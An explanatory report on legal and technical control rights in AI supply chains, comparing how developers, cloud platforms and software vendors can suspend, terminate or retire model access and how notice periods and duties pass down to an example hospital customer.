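# Control rights over downstream fine-tuning and deployment in AI supply chains

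## What does it mean to hold a right to stop someone else's AI model?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not train the models they rely on. They buy a product from a firm that has built on another company's model, often with a cloud platform between the two. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership and other ties. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". They warn that a local failure can spread through the whole system when a few organisations control an input that many others need.

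A control right is a legal or technical power to decide whether and how another party may keep using or modifying a model. Legal power comes from a contract, a licence or a statute. Technical power comes from running the computers, because whoever operates the server can turn the model off even without a legal right to do so. The two powers often belong to different organisations.

### The example chain

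An example supply chain has four organisations. The developer is a company that trains a general-purpose language model, called the foundation model. The distributor is a cloud platform that offers the model to its own customers. The fine-tuner is a software firm that adapts the model to draft clinical letters, such as the letter a specialist sends to a family doctor after an appointment. The fourth organisation is a hospital that buys the letter-drafting product. The hospital is a deployer because it puts the product to use, and the end customer because it is last in the chain. Its only contract is with the software firm.

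*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, another fine-tunes it, and two hospitals supply data. The word "chain" simplifies these relationships, because a hospital that supplies old letters for training is upstream of the product it later buys.

A model's weights are the numbers that record how strongly the nodes of its neural network connect, and they largely determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these numbers, and fine-tuning as further training on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. In the example, the software firm would use past consultation notes and the letters that doctors wrote from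 them. The resulting weights mix the developer's work with the firm's. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a soup rather than a set of Lego bricks, since nobody can easily tell from the finished model which contribution produced which behaviour.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, write that a model is an inert artifact until someone deploys it as a service, with computers to run it and an interface for people to use it. A party that wants to stop a model can therefore target the model's weights or the service, and which of them it can reach depends on how the model was delivered.

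### Three forms of delivery

The first form is access over an application programming interface (API). The software firm's program sends text to a remote server and receives a reply, and the weights never leave that server. In *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of template contract terms for companies that buy AI, Bridge, Costales and colleagues treat this as a right to use a service rather than a licence to the model, because the customer never holds a copy. They caution that some API products download components to the customer's own systems, and that those components need a proper licence.

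Whoever operates the server can stop the model at once, and the operator is not always the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and runs, and the developer cannot access those accounts, their logs, or customers' prompts and the model's replies. A developer that wanted to cut off one Bedrock customer would therefore need AWS to act, and would need evidence from somewhere other than those logs.

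A cloud's customers can get the same models on different terms. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a second product in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, operates the system itself while AWS checks customers' credentials and handles billing. Either company can cut off a customer's access to this product, AWS by refusing the login and Anthropic by refusing to run the request. The two products use separate computing capacity, and a customer can move work from one to the other if one fails. A software firm with accounts on both could keep using the model if one operator cut off its access, but not if Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere.

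In hosted fine-tuning, the second form, the software firm uploads its training data and the developer or the cloud provider does the computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this co-creation, in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the machines, the downstream firm supplies data and expertise, and the customised model runs as a hosted service. The firm in the example would hold no copy of the product, even though it would have contributed most of what makes it useful to a hospital. The host can switch off the fine-tuned model as easily as the original.

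The third form gives the user a copy of the weights, either under a private licence or because the developer has published them for download (an open-weight model). Bridge and colleagues regard a private installation as a true software licence, since the customer possesses a copy. The developer can still demand that the customer stop, and can go to court, but it has no server to turn off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that developers cannot recall published weights.

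However, having the weights does not always make a firm independent. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that nearly all AI deployments depend on the large cloud companies for computing, storage and networks. If the software firm runs its own copy of the weights on rented machines, the owner of those machines can stop the model even if it played no part in licensing it.

| Form of delivery | Where the weights are | Who can physically stop the model | Who can only demand a stop |
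|---|---|---|---|
| Access over an API | On the developer's or distributor's servers | The operator of those servers | The developer, if the distributor operates the servers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | On the host's servers, including the fine-tuned version | The host | The developer, if a cloud platform is the host |
| Weights in the user's hands | On the user's own or rented machines | The user, and the owner of any rented machines | The developer, and a distributor that does not own the machines |

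In all three forms, the hospital can stop using the product, and the software firm can usually close its own application. Neither can keep a hosted model running after the host turns it off.

### Kinds of stop

People use "cut off" to mean several different things. A suspension stops access temporarily but leaves the contract in force. For example, the cloud platform might block the software firm's account while it investigates a burst of suspicious requests, then restore it three days later. Termination ends the contract or licence, along with the right to use the model. If the software firm stopped paying its bills, the cloud platform might suspend the account first and terminate the contract later.

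Retirement is the scheduled withdrawal of an old model version from every customer, and it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. For example, Anthropic's list of models on Claude Platform on AWS marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, the usual label for a version approaching retirement, while newer versions remain available.

A public authority initiates a legally ordered withdrawal, and the developer may disagree with the order. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all customers to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) sets out its objections.

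Some control rights let a company limit the use of a model without stopping it. The distributor may cap the number of requests an hour, or the developer may block questions about drug doses while letting ordinary letters through. A severe cap can have nearly the same effect as a suspension. A hospital that needs 4,000 letters a day and receives 400 has lost most of the service, even though every contract in the chain remains in force.

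The hospital may be unable to tell these events apart at first. They differ in how long the stop will last and whether anyone can reverse it. A firm can answer an accusation or pay a debt, but it has nothing to correct when a developer retires an old version.

### Thresholds, periods and duties that pass down the chain

A stoppage threshold defines what event allows or requires a party to stop a use, and how strong the evidence of that event must be. For example, the event might be misuse of patient data. If the cloud provider can act on reasonable suspicion of misuse, it will stop more uses, and stop more of them by mistake, than if it needs proof.

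Evidence is also unevenly spread. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know of the limitations that developers and deployers have found, so no single actor has the complete picture. For example, the hospital may be first to notice that draft letters leave out allergies, and the developer may already know that this version of the model tends to drop items from long lists.

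Passing information between them does not fully solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when a downstream firm explains a model's decision by combining explanations from each of its suppliers. They proved that, for a simple chain and under stated mathematical assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of links. In their simulations, which used small networks and artificial data, the combined explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer or had more branches. The size of the effect in a clinical product is unknown, but these results give some reason to doubt that the software firm could work out from its suppliers' accounts alone why a particular letter went wrong.

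The notice period is the time between the warning of a stop and the stop itself. The cure period is the time a party in breach has to fix the breach before termination takes effect. Retiring a model involves a notice period but no cure period, because nobody has breached anything.

Finally, a flow-down clause requires a party to impose the same duties on those it supplies. Suppose the developer bans sending AI-drafted clinical letters that no clinician has read. Under the clause, the cloud platform must write that ban into its contract with the software firm, which must do the same in its contract with the hospital. If a doctor then sends such a letter unread, the hospital breaches its contract with the firm, and the cloud platform may be able to take action against the firm.

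Duties pass down the chain in this way, but protections may not. If the developer gives the cloud provider 60 days' warning before retiring a model, and the provider takes 15 days to pass the warning on, the software firm has only 45 days' notice. If the firm has promised the hospital 90 days, it is already 45 days short. On the retirement date, the developer's stop forces a stop at each link below it, which is a stop cascade.

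### Privity: who can enforce which promise

In the example, the developer contracts with the cloud provider, the cloud provider with the software firm, and the software firm with the hospital. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only its parties, and only they can enforce it. The Lord Chancellor's Department (1999) explains in its notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* that the English rule kept an outsider from suing even when the parties had made the contract for that outsider's benefit.

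The Act loosened the rule by letting an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and the contract does not show that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, so "hospitals that use the product" might be enough. Once the right exists, the parties generally cannot change the contract in a way that affects that right without the outsider's consent, unless they have provided for this in advance.

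A developer with thousands of downstream users has an obvious reason to avoid that result, and the parties can exclude it. Vogenauer (2012), in *Contract in Favour of a Third Party*, reported that most commercial parties seemed to contract out of the Act routinely, which leaves the old rule in force between them. His observation predates the market for foundation models, but the incentive is no weaker there. American law reaches a similar result through a different rule. *Third Party Beneficiaries*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, gives the general rule that outsiders cannot enforce a contract, except those whom the parties intended to benefit.

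For the hospital, the consequence is that it ordinarily cannot sue the developer for breaking a promise made to the cloud platform, such as a promise of 60 days' warning. It has to claim against the software firm, which may in turn claim against the cloud, and each contract may set its own limit on damages. The rule works in the other direction as well. The developer ordinarily cannot sue the hospital in contract for ignoring its rules of use, which is why developers need flow-down clauses. (Claims that do not depend on the contract, for negligence for instance, are a separate matter, and the 1999 Act leaves them untouched.)

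How a firm buys access to a model can determine whether it has a direct contract with the developer. A software firm that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS also accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, so it has a direct contract with Anthropic even though AWS sends the bill. The firm's hospital customers still have no direct contract with Anthropic.

A developer that runs the model itself can end the hospital's service without ever having dealt with the hospital. The hospital may then have no contractual claim against the developer, because under the doctrine of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it.

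### How upstream choices constrain downstream firms

A developer can also affect downstream firms without stopping anything. Hopkins and colleagues use "dispersed control" for cases in which a downstream firm cannot reverse an upstream change by adjusting its own part of the work. If an updated model starts to write letters in a different style, the software firm may be able to correct this with more fine-tuning, or it may have to change supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that changing supplier is expensive when a firm has built its application around one model's quirks.

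Hopkins and colleagues tested the broader idea by training image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs with misleading land or water backgrounds. They treated the background as a sensitive attribute, like race or sex in a hiring tool, and penalised the base models to varying degrees for treating the two backgrounds unequally. They then fine-tuned each base model under a separate fairness requirement, training more than 10,000 models in all. The stronger the constraint on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost in reaching a given level of fairness. The upstream constraint affected this trade-off more than the downstream one.

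They also prove, for a simplified model of fine-tuning, that a fine-tuner can undo an upstream constraint, but only by doing worse on its other aims. They stress that this is not an argument against fairness requirements, since they expect any upstream design choice to have some downstream effect of this kind.

The experiment is a limited guide to the hospital's case because the classifiers were small and the fine-tuning changed only their final layer. A firm that retrains more of a language model can presumably change its behaviour more. Still, the result matters if the developer retires the model behind the letter-drafting product. The firm can run the same fine-tuning on the replacement, but it cannot assume that the same data will produce the same product.

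## What do developers' contracts let them stop, and with how much warning?

A software firm that buys access to a model directly from its developer usually accepts the developer's standard business terms, though a large customer may negotiate its own. A firm that buys through a cloud platform must deal with the platform's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement both have separate clauses for termination and suspension. In most cases the two companies must give 30 days' warning before they terminate, but neither guarantees any warning before it suspends access.

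The OpenAI clauses described below come from the May 2025 version of the company's terms. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. The service's summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, lists three grounds for suspension, which correspond to those in the 2025 version. However, an AI model wrote the summary and no person checked it, so the exact wording may differ.

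### Ending the contract

Anthropic may end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, while the customer may leave without advance notice. If either side commits a material (serious) breach, the other may terminate on 30 days' notice that details the breach, and the breaching side has those 30 days to fix it. Anthropic may terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to supply the customer.

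OpenAI has no general right to terminate early without a reason. The order form sets the length of the service, and before that term ends OpenAI may terminate mainly for insolvency or for a material breach that the customer has not fixed within 30 days of written notice. It may also withdraw the service, with a refund of unused prepayments, if an intellectual property claim threatens the service and OpenAI finds no practical workaround. A firm with a two-year order form is therefore better protected against termination for commercial reasons than a firm on Anthropic's standard terms. On termination, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment falls due at once, unless the customer terminated for cause.

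### Anthropic's power to suspend

The grounds for suspension are much wider. Anthropic may suspend all or part of the service if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service, that the service is at risk, or that the customer or any user is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its ban on building competing products. It may also suspend the service if it is legally barred from supplying the customer or if the cost of supplying the customer rises materially.

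"Users" here includes the customer's own customers. In the example chain, a doctor at one hospital who misuses the letter-drafting product could give Anthropic grounds to suspend the software firm, which would also cut off every other hospital the firm serves. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its identity and its use of the model. Anthropic can suspend a customer that fails to answer, even though the hospital may have the information.

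Anthropic is within its rights to suspend service if it reasonably believes there was a violation, even if it is mistaken, and it accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost profits and data. If the belief had no reasonable basis, the customer could argue that the clause never applied and claim for breach of contract. Anthropic caps such claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months and excludes the cost of buying a substitute service.

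Anthropic may also suspend its customers if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to deliver the model. A stop can therefore start above the developer, for example with a data-centre operator, and pass down to customers. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but it sets no minimum notice period and does not promise notice in advance.

### OpenAI's two powers to suspend

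OpenAI's terms, unlike Anthropic's, give it a narrower power to act against individual end users. If an end user breaks the agreement or causes what OpenAI calls a "Security Emergency", OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend or close that user's account, and may suspend or close it itself if the customer does not act promptly.

This works well for an employee with a ChatGPT Enterprise account, which OpenAI can close without affecting anyone else's. It works less well for products built on the API. A doctor who uses the letter-drafting product probably logs in to the software firm's application and has no OpenAI account. If the firm refuses to act, OpenAI may have to cut off the firm's entire access to stop that one doctor.

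OpenAI's second power is to limit or suspend a customer's access to the whole service. OpenAI may do this if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if it is necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency, and it does not have to try the narrower power first. The customer also promises not to permit its users to break the rules, so a user's violation can also count as a violation by the customer.

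A Security Emergency is any use by the customer or its users that "could reasonably result in" a security risk, a credible risk of harm, a violation of someone's rights, or legal liability for OpenAI or anyone else. The definition doesn't require urgency. A product that sometimes left allergies out of clinical letters would probably meet it, because a family doctor might rely on the letter when prescribing. Whether a suspension was necessary is a separate test, and the firm might avoid suspension by requiring a doctor to check every letter.

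OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer before it suspends the service, but it may act without notice where reasonably necessary. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer has solved the problem. It promises reasonable efforts to tailor the suspension narrowly only in Security Emergencies, so a customer that breaks a usage policy in some harmless way has no such promise that OpenAI will leave the rest of its service running.

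On paper, OpenAI needs stronger grounds than Anthropic to suspend a customer for policy violations, because the customer must actually have broken the rules and reasonable suspicion is not enough. A firm that OpenAI suspended by mistake could therefore claim breach of contract, although OpenAI generally excludes lost profits and caps its liability at 12 months of payments. The agreement also expressly rules out contractual rights for third parties such as the hospital.

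### Older terms, government terms and Google's terms

OpenAI's 2023 *Business terms* let it suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The 2025 agreement allows suspension for a single violation of any size, without that promise. However, the older terms also let OpenAI terminate the contract on the same grounds, without the 30-day cure period in the 2025 agreement. The change was probably bad for firms that need the model every day, because OpenAI can now interrupt their service more easily, even though it is harder for it to end their contracts.

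The US government has better terms. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. That version leaves policy violations out of its main list of grounds for suspending the service, although an attached addendum still mentions suspension for violations, subject to the government's disputes procedure. A suspension can last only as long as reasonably necessary, and OpenAI must keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending. The definition of a Security Emergency is the same as in the 2025 agreement, so OpenAI could still act quickly against a dangerous use. The addendum attributes its changes to procurement law, which a private hospital or software firm cannot invoke.

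Google's terms give customers less warning than the other two companies' terms do. Developers who use the Gemini API must accept Google's general API terms. Under the 2021 version, Google may suspend access without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has violated them. According to Google's summary of changes to the terms, it may also end access to all or part of an API for any reason, at any time and without liability. Google may monitor how customers use its APIs, including by using a customer's own application to look for security problems.

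| Terms and version | Power and trigger | Standard of proof | Notice | Cure period | Scope | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, undated | Termination for any reason | None | 30 days | None | Whole contract | Up to 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, undated | Termination for material breach | Actual breach | 30 days | 30 days | Whole contract | Up to 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, undated | Termination because the law forbids supply | Reasonable belief | Immediate, with notice | None | Whole contract | Up to 12 months' fees |
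| Anthropic, undated | Suspension for rule-breaking, risk to the service, a legal bar, higher costs or a vendor's cut-off | Reasonable belief, or the vendor's cut-off itself | Reasonable efforts, no minimum | None before the stop | Any part or all of the service | None accepted |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Termination for material breach | Actual breach | 30 days | 30 days | Whole contract | Up to 12 months' payments |
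| OpenAI, May 2025 | Suspension of an end user for a violation or Security Emergency | Actual violation, or a use that fits the definition | Request to the customer first | Customer must act promptly | One user's account | Up to 12 months' payments |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Suspension of the service for a legal duty, violation or Security Emergency | Actual duty or violation, or necessity in an emergency | Reasonable efforts, possibly none | None before the stop | Part or all, with tailoring in emergencies | Up to 12 months' payments |
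| OpenAI, US government, April 2026 | Suspension of the service for a legal duty or Security Emergency | Actual duty, or necessity in an emergency | Reasonable efforts, possibly none | None before the stop | Part or all, for as long as necessary | Up to 12 months' payments, with more exceptions |
| Google, 2021 | Suspension for a suspected violation | Reasonable belief | None | None before the stop | The customer or its application | No separate rule in the suspension clause |
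| Google, undated summary | Ending access for any reason | None | None | None | Any API or part of one | None accepted |

### Why 30 days' notice protects so little

Suppose the developer suspects on 1 March that the software firm is letting hospitals send letters that no doctor has read. The developer can start a termination, suspend the firm, or do both. If it only starts a termination, it must describe the breach in a notice, and the firm has until 31 March to fix it while the model keeps running. If it suspends the firm, the model stops on 1 March. If it does both, the firm still has 30 days to fix the breach, but its product is down in the meantime.

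Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a maximum length for a suspension, and one lasting several months could damage a small firm as much as a termination. The customer's obligations continue during a suspension, including the minimum spending commitments in some OpenAI order forms. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also allow it to suspend or terminate a customer's balance of prepaid credits.

A customer that disputes the suspension has few quick options. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal negotiation before either side can go to arbitration, and OpenAI requires 60. Anthropic's terms still let either side seek equitable relief, such as a court order to restore access. OpenAI's exceptions to arbitration cover court orders to stop misuse of its services, but not orders to restore access. The hospital may have changed supplier long before an arbitrator hears the case.

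There is a good reason to let developers suspend access quickly. If criminals steal the firm's credentials and use the model to attack other companies, 30 days' notice would give them another month. But developers can also suspend access just as quickly when the case isn't urgent. Suspension over a late reply to a request for information could wait a week, and suspension over a rise in the developer's costs could probably wait longer.

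The 30-day notice is most useful when the developer wants to end the relationship but has no complaint about the customer. Even then, it may be too short for a hospital that has to test a replacement product before doctors can use it.

### Usage policies as triggers

The main contracts list few forbidden uses. Most of the detail is in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which the contract makes binding. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions across 30 developers' policies. The policies varied widely, and developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. The count predates revisions by both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI no longer requires a violation to be repeated or material before it can suspend a customer.

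The differences between policies matter for the letter-drafting product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid automating high-stakes decisions in medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. A letter that summarises an appointment may not count as a decision, but one that includes a medication change for the family doctor to make might. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which take priority over the main agreement, add that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment and make the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use.

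Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, prohibited any use in clinical practice. OpenAI allowed such use with human review, so a software firm that moved a clinical product from OpenAI to Google at that time, perhaps to escape a suspension, would have broken Google's terms.

Illegal use can also lead a developer to stop service, because all three companies require customers to comply with the law. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note, gives an example from California. Under a state law in force since January 2025, AI-generated messages to patients that contain clinical information must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider, unless a licensed professional has read and approved them. A hospital that ignored this rule would give the developer grounds to suspend the software firm.

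Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models, which affects firms that want to become less dependent on a developer. For example, a software firm might want to train its own small model on several thousand letters drafted by the developer's model. OpenAI lets customers use such material to fine-tune models inside its own service and to train classifiers that they do not distribute, but these exceptions do not cover a commercial letter-writing model that runs elsewhere. It is arguable whether such a model "competes" with a general-purpose one, but the firm could lose access to the developer's model during the dispute.

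### Rules that change during the contract

A firm that complies with every rule when it signs can later break one without changing its product, because the developer can change the rules. Anthropic may change its terms, including its usage policy, and the changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or notifies the customer. Changes that respond to new law take effect immediately. Changes do not apply retroactively.

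OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of updates that materially affect the customer's rights or obligations, but it decides "in its sole judgment" which updates do. Other updates apply as soon as OpenAI posts them. A customer that disagrees with an update may stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination clause. That clause covers only breach and insolvency, so it is little help to a customer that merely dislikes a new rule. Such a customer might have to stop using the model and still pay the rest of its minimum commitment.

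When both parties have signed a customer's order form, later updates to the rules do not apply to it, except those for legal changes and newly launched features. A firm that bought the same service through an automated web page does not get this protection. A hospital may therefore want to ask its software firm how the firm bought its access, since the answer affects how quickly the rules can change.

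Developers can change their terms often. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists six superseded versions of the Gemini API terms from 2025, two of them dated ten days apart in October. A software firm would have had to read every version to learn how important each change was. Some revisions leave the rules that matter to a given product unchanged. For example, OpenAI's policies banned automating high-stakes medical decisions without review both before and after the update of 29 October 2025.

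### Country and ownership

Some triggers depend on where a customer is or who owns it. OpenAI bars customers and end users from accessing its services outside the countries on its supported list, which it may change, and says violations may lead to suspension. It also requires customers to vouch that none of their end users is on a US government list of restricted parties. Anthropic's contract includes its supported regions policy, and Anthropic may suspend access if any user violates it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also limit access to available regions. A doctor who opened the letter-drafting product while travelling in an unsupported country could break these rules without knowing they exist.

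The software firm can reduce this risk by blocking logins from unsupported countries, but ownership is harder to manage. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. It said it was concerned that governments could legally compel such owners to share data or cooperate with their intelligence services.

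Under a rule of this kind, a firm can lose its right to use the model because its ownership changes. Suppose a Chinese company buys 60% of the software firm. The product, staff and hospitals stay the same, but the firm is no longer eligible. Better monitoring or new instructions to doctors would not restore its eligibility; the new owner would have to sell at least part of its stake. The hospital might learn of the sale only when the product stopped working, unless its contract required the software firm to report a change of ownership.

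## How do triggers and notice periods change on the way to the end customer?

Suppose the software firm in the example chain uses one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service. The hospital then depends on the terms set by Anthropic, AWS and the software firm. Any of the three companies can stop the letter-drafting product, and each has its own grounds and notice periods.

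### Two contracts for one model

AWS's *Service Terms* (2026) class other companies' models on Bedrock as third-party content. A customer that uses one of these models accepts additional terms, which AWS lists in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic, Cohere and several other developers sell their own models on Bedrock, each under its own agreement with the customer. The software firm therefore has contracts with both Anthropic and AWS.

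Anthropic's Bedrock terms, dated August 2025, give Anthropic the same rights to suspend and terminate as its ordinary commercial terms, although only AWS can carry out a suspension on Bedrock. The agreement used by Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, expressly lets Cohere require the cloud platform to suspend a customer if it reasonably suspects a material breach that the customer has not fixed within 14 days of written notice. If the suspected breach could cause irreparable harm or put other customers at risk, Cohere need only try to give as much warning as is practical. The agreement also ends automatically if the platform stops offering Cohere's models to the customer.

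AWS itself sells Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma models, subject to each developer's published licence. A firm that chooses one of these has a sales contract only with AWS, so the choice of model affects how many companies can suspend the product under a contract.

### What AWS can stop on its own

Under its own *Customer Agreement* of June 2026, AWS (2026) may also suspend a customer or any of the customer's end users as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could harm its systems, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or any third party to liability. Material breach, late payment and insolvency are further grounds for suspension. The liability ground is wide. A letter that leaves out an allergy could expose the hospital to a claim, so AWS might be entitled to act even if nobody had broken one of Anthropic's rules.

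A suspension by AWS can also do more damage than one by Anthropic, because it can cover every AWS service the firm uses. If the firm keeps its login system and stored letters on AWS, it could lose access to them along with the model. It would still owe any charges it incurred during the suspension.

AWS may terminate the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It may terminate immediately if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed or remains unfixed after 30 days, or if it loses a partner whose technology it uses to provide its services. It may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government body's request, even without a court order.

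A shorter deadline applies to what AWS calls prohibited content. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term, it notifies the customer and may ask for the content's removal. The customer then has two business days before AWS may remove the content itself, or suspend the service if it cannot remove it. AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal. Text that a model generates counts as the customer's content, so the rule could apply to a stored letter. If AWS sent its notice on a Friday, the software firm would have until Tuesday to find the letter, speak to the hospital and act.

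AWS makes one much more generous promise, which is to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material functionality of a generally available service that the customer is using. The promise does not apply in emergencies, when the law requires the change, or when AWS is responding to the loss of licence rights related to third-party intellectual property. One developer's model may also not count as a "material functionality" of Bedrock, which offers many models. For Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product that Anthropic operates, AWS promises notice of discontinuation only where practicable. A software firm would therefore be unwise to promise a hospital 12 months' notice based on this clause.

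| Who acts | Power | Main ground | Least warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspend any or all services | Security risk, possible liability or fraud, material breach, late payment, insolvency | None beyond the notice itself |
| AWS | Remove content or suspend service | Reasonable belief that content is prohibited | Two business days, or none for illegal content |
| AWS | Terminate the agreement | Any reason | 30 days |
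| AWS | Terminate the agreement | Loss of a technology partner, or a legal duty or government request | None beyond the notice itself |
| AWS | Discontinue a material functionality | Any reason | 12 months, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, through Bedrock | Suspend access to the model | Reasonable belief in a violation or risk, among others | No minimum |
| Cohere, through Bedrock | Require the cloud to suspend a customer | Reasonable suspicion of a material breach | 14 days to fix it |
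| Cohere, through Bedrock | Require the cloud to suspend a customer | Risk of irreparable harm or risk to other customers | As much as is practical |

### Google Cloud and its resellers

Google is both a developer and a distributor. In October 2024, Google Cloud added a suspension clause titled "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to its terms (Google Cloud, 2026). According to its documentation on abuse monitoring, authorised employees may review prompts that Google has flagged and may ask the customer to explain them. A customer that does not address the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, may lose access to Google's AI platform or to all of Google Cloud. This monitoring covers Google's own language models.

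According to a support page from around 2024, Google emails warnings to the project's owner, at the address used to create the project. If the engineer who set up the letter-drafting product has left the software firm, a warning could go unread until Google suspends the project. Google can also suspend a project without warning over an emergency security issue. It answers most appeals within two business days.

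Some firms buy Google Cloud through a reseller, which adds another link. Under Google's guide for resellers, a reseller may suspend its customer, for example over unpaid bills, and Google may also suspend the customer directly in rare cases. The reseller sets the customer's terms of use and must explain the suspension, and the customer must work with the reseller to lift it. A hospital that wanted its letters back would have to ask the software firm, which would have to ask the reseller, which might have to ask Google. Each link can therefore delay both the warning and the restoration of service.

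Cure periods may be getting less reliable too. ConductAtlas (2026) reported in September that Google no longer has to give business customers 30 days to fix a material breach if it decides the breach cannot be fixed. The summary is machine-written. If it is accurate, the change brings Google closer to AWS and Cohere, whose terms contain similar exceptions.

### What the hospital's contract contains

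The software firm has to decide how to pass on the rules it has accepted. It can copy a rule into its contract with the hospital, incorporate it by reference (usually with a link), or leave it out.

Hyland, a business software company, relies entirely on links in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026). The terms make any model Hyland provides through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the applicable developer's terms, and give a web address for each. This keeps Hyland's terms short and up to date, but the linked terms can change quickly, since AWS's changes can take effect as soon as AWS posts them. The developers' page also contains many companies' agreements, and Hyland's AI terms do not name the models in its products, so a customer such as a hospital would have to ask which model it was using before it could tell which rules applied.

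IPsoft, another software company, links to the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in its terms for AI features. The terms also forbid customers to use the features or their output to train other AI models, or to present any output as approved by IPsoft. The training ban is wider than the developers' bans on building competing models because it also covers models that don't compete. A hospital that used AI-drafted letters to train a small internal sorting tool might comply with the developer's rule and still break the vendor's.

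Promises of notice are less likely to reach the hospital. Hyland's AI terms link to AWS's service terms but not to its customer agreement, which promises 12 months' notice. Hyland does link to a page where Anthropic promises 30 days' notice before termination, but Anthropic makes that promise to its own customer, the software firm. The hospital could argue that the link made the software firm promise the same 30 days, but a sentence that makes a model "subject to" someone else's terms is weak support for that. Hyland's AI terms set no notice period, so any promise of notice would have to come from the main agreement.

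| Upstream term | How the software vendor treats it | Effect on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage policy | Hyland and IPsoft link to it | It must follow the policy |
| Ban on training competing models | IPsoft writes a wider ban of its own | It must follow the wider ban |
| Anthropic's 30 days' notice of termination | Hyland links to it, but Anthropic owes it to its own customer | It probably cannot enforce the promise |
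| AWS's 12 months' notice of discontinuation | Hyland's AI terms do not link to it | It loses the promise unless another contract repeats it |
| AWS's power to suspend immediately | Hyland's AI terms do not link to it | The product stops anyway |

The last row explains much of the imbalance. A software firm has to pass on restrictions because it is responsible to its upstream provider for its users' conduct. Google Cloud (2025), for instance, required customers not to allow their end users to break its acceptable use policy. The upstream provider can suspend service without a clause in the hospital's contract, but a promise of notice does little for the hospital unless someone makes that promise to it directly.

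Two vendors' documents are too small a sample to establish what is normal in the industry, and a large hospital group may negotiate better terms. But the software firm has little reason to offer longer notice than it receives itself.

### Why triggers accumulate

The hospital can lose service on any ground for suspension held by any company above it in the chain. Even if it follows every rule, it can lose the product because the software firm paid AWS late or because AWS had a dispute with a supplier. Where the companies' rules differ, the hospital has to satisfy the strictest one on each point. Cohere's terms list countries where customers may not use its models, and the cloud platform, as well as Cohere, may add to the list by advising the customer.

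Suppose the developer, the cloud platform and the software firm each have a 1% chance of wrongly suspending the service in any year, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so the hospital faces a risk of about 3% a year, even though each company can truthfully describe its own risk as 1%. Over five years, the hospital's risk would be about 14%.

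In practice the mistakes would probably not be independent. AWS may look for violations of developers' policies as well as its own, so a single mistaken detection could give both AWS and the developer a reason to act. With these error rates, the hospital's risk would be between 1% a year, if one false alarm always led all three companies to act, and 3%, if no two companies ever made a mistake in the same year.

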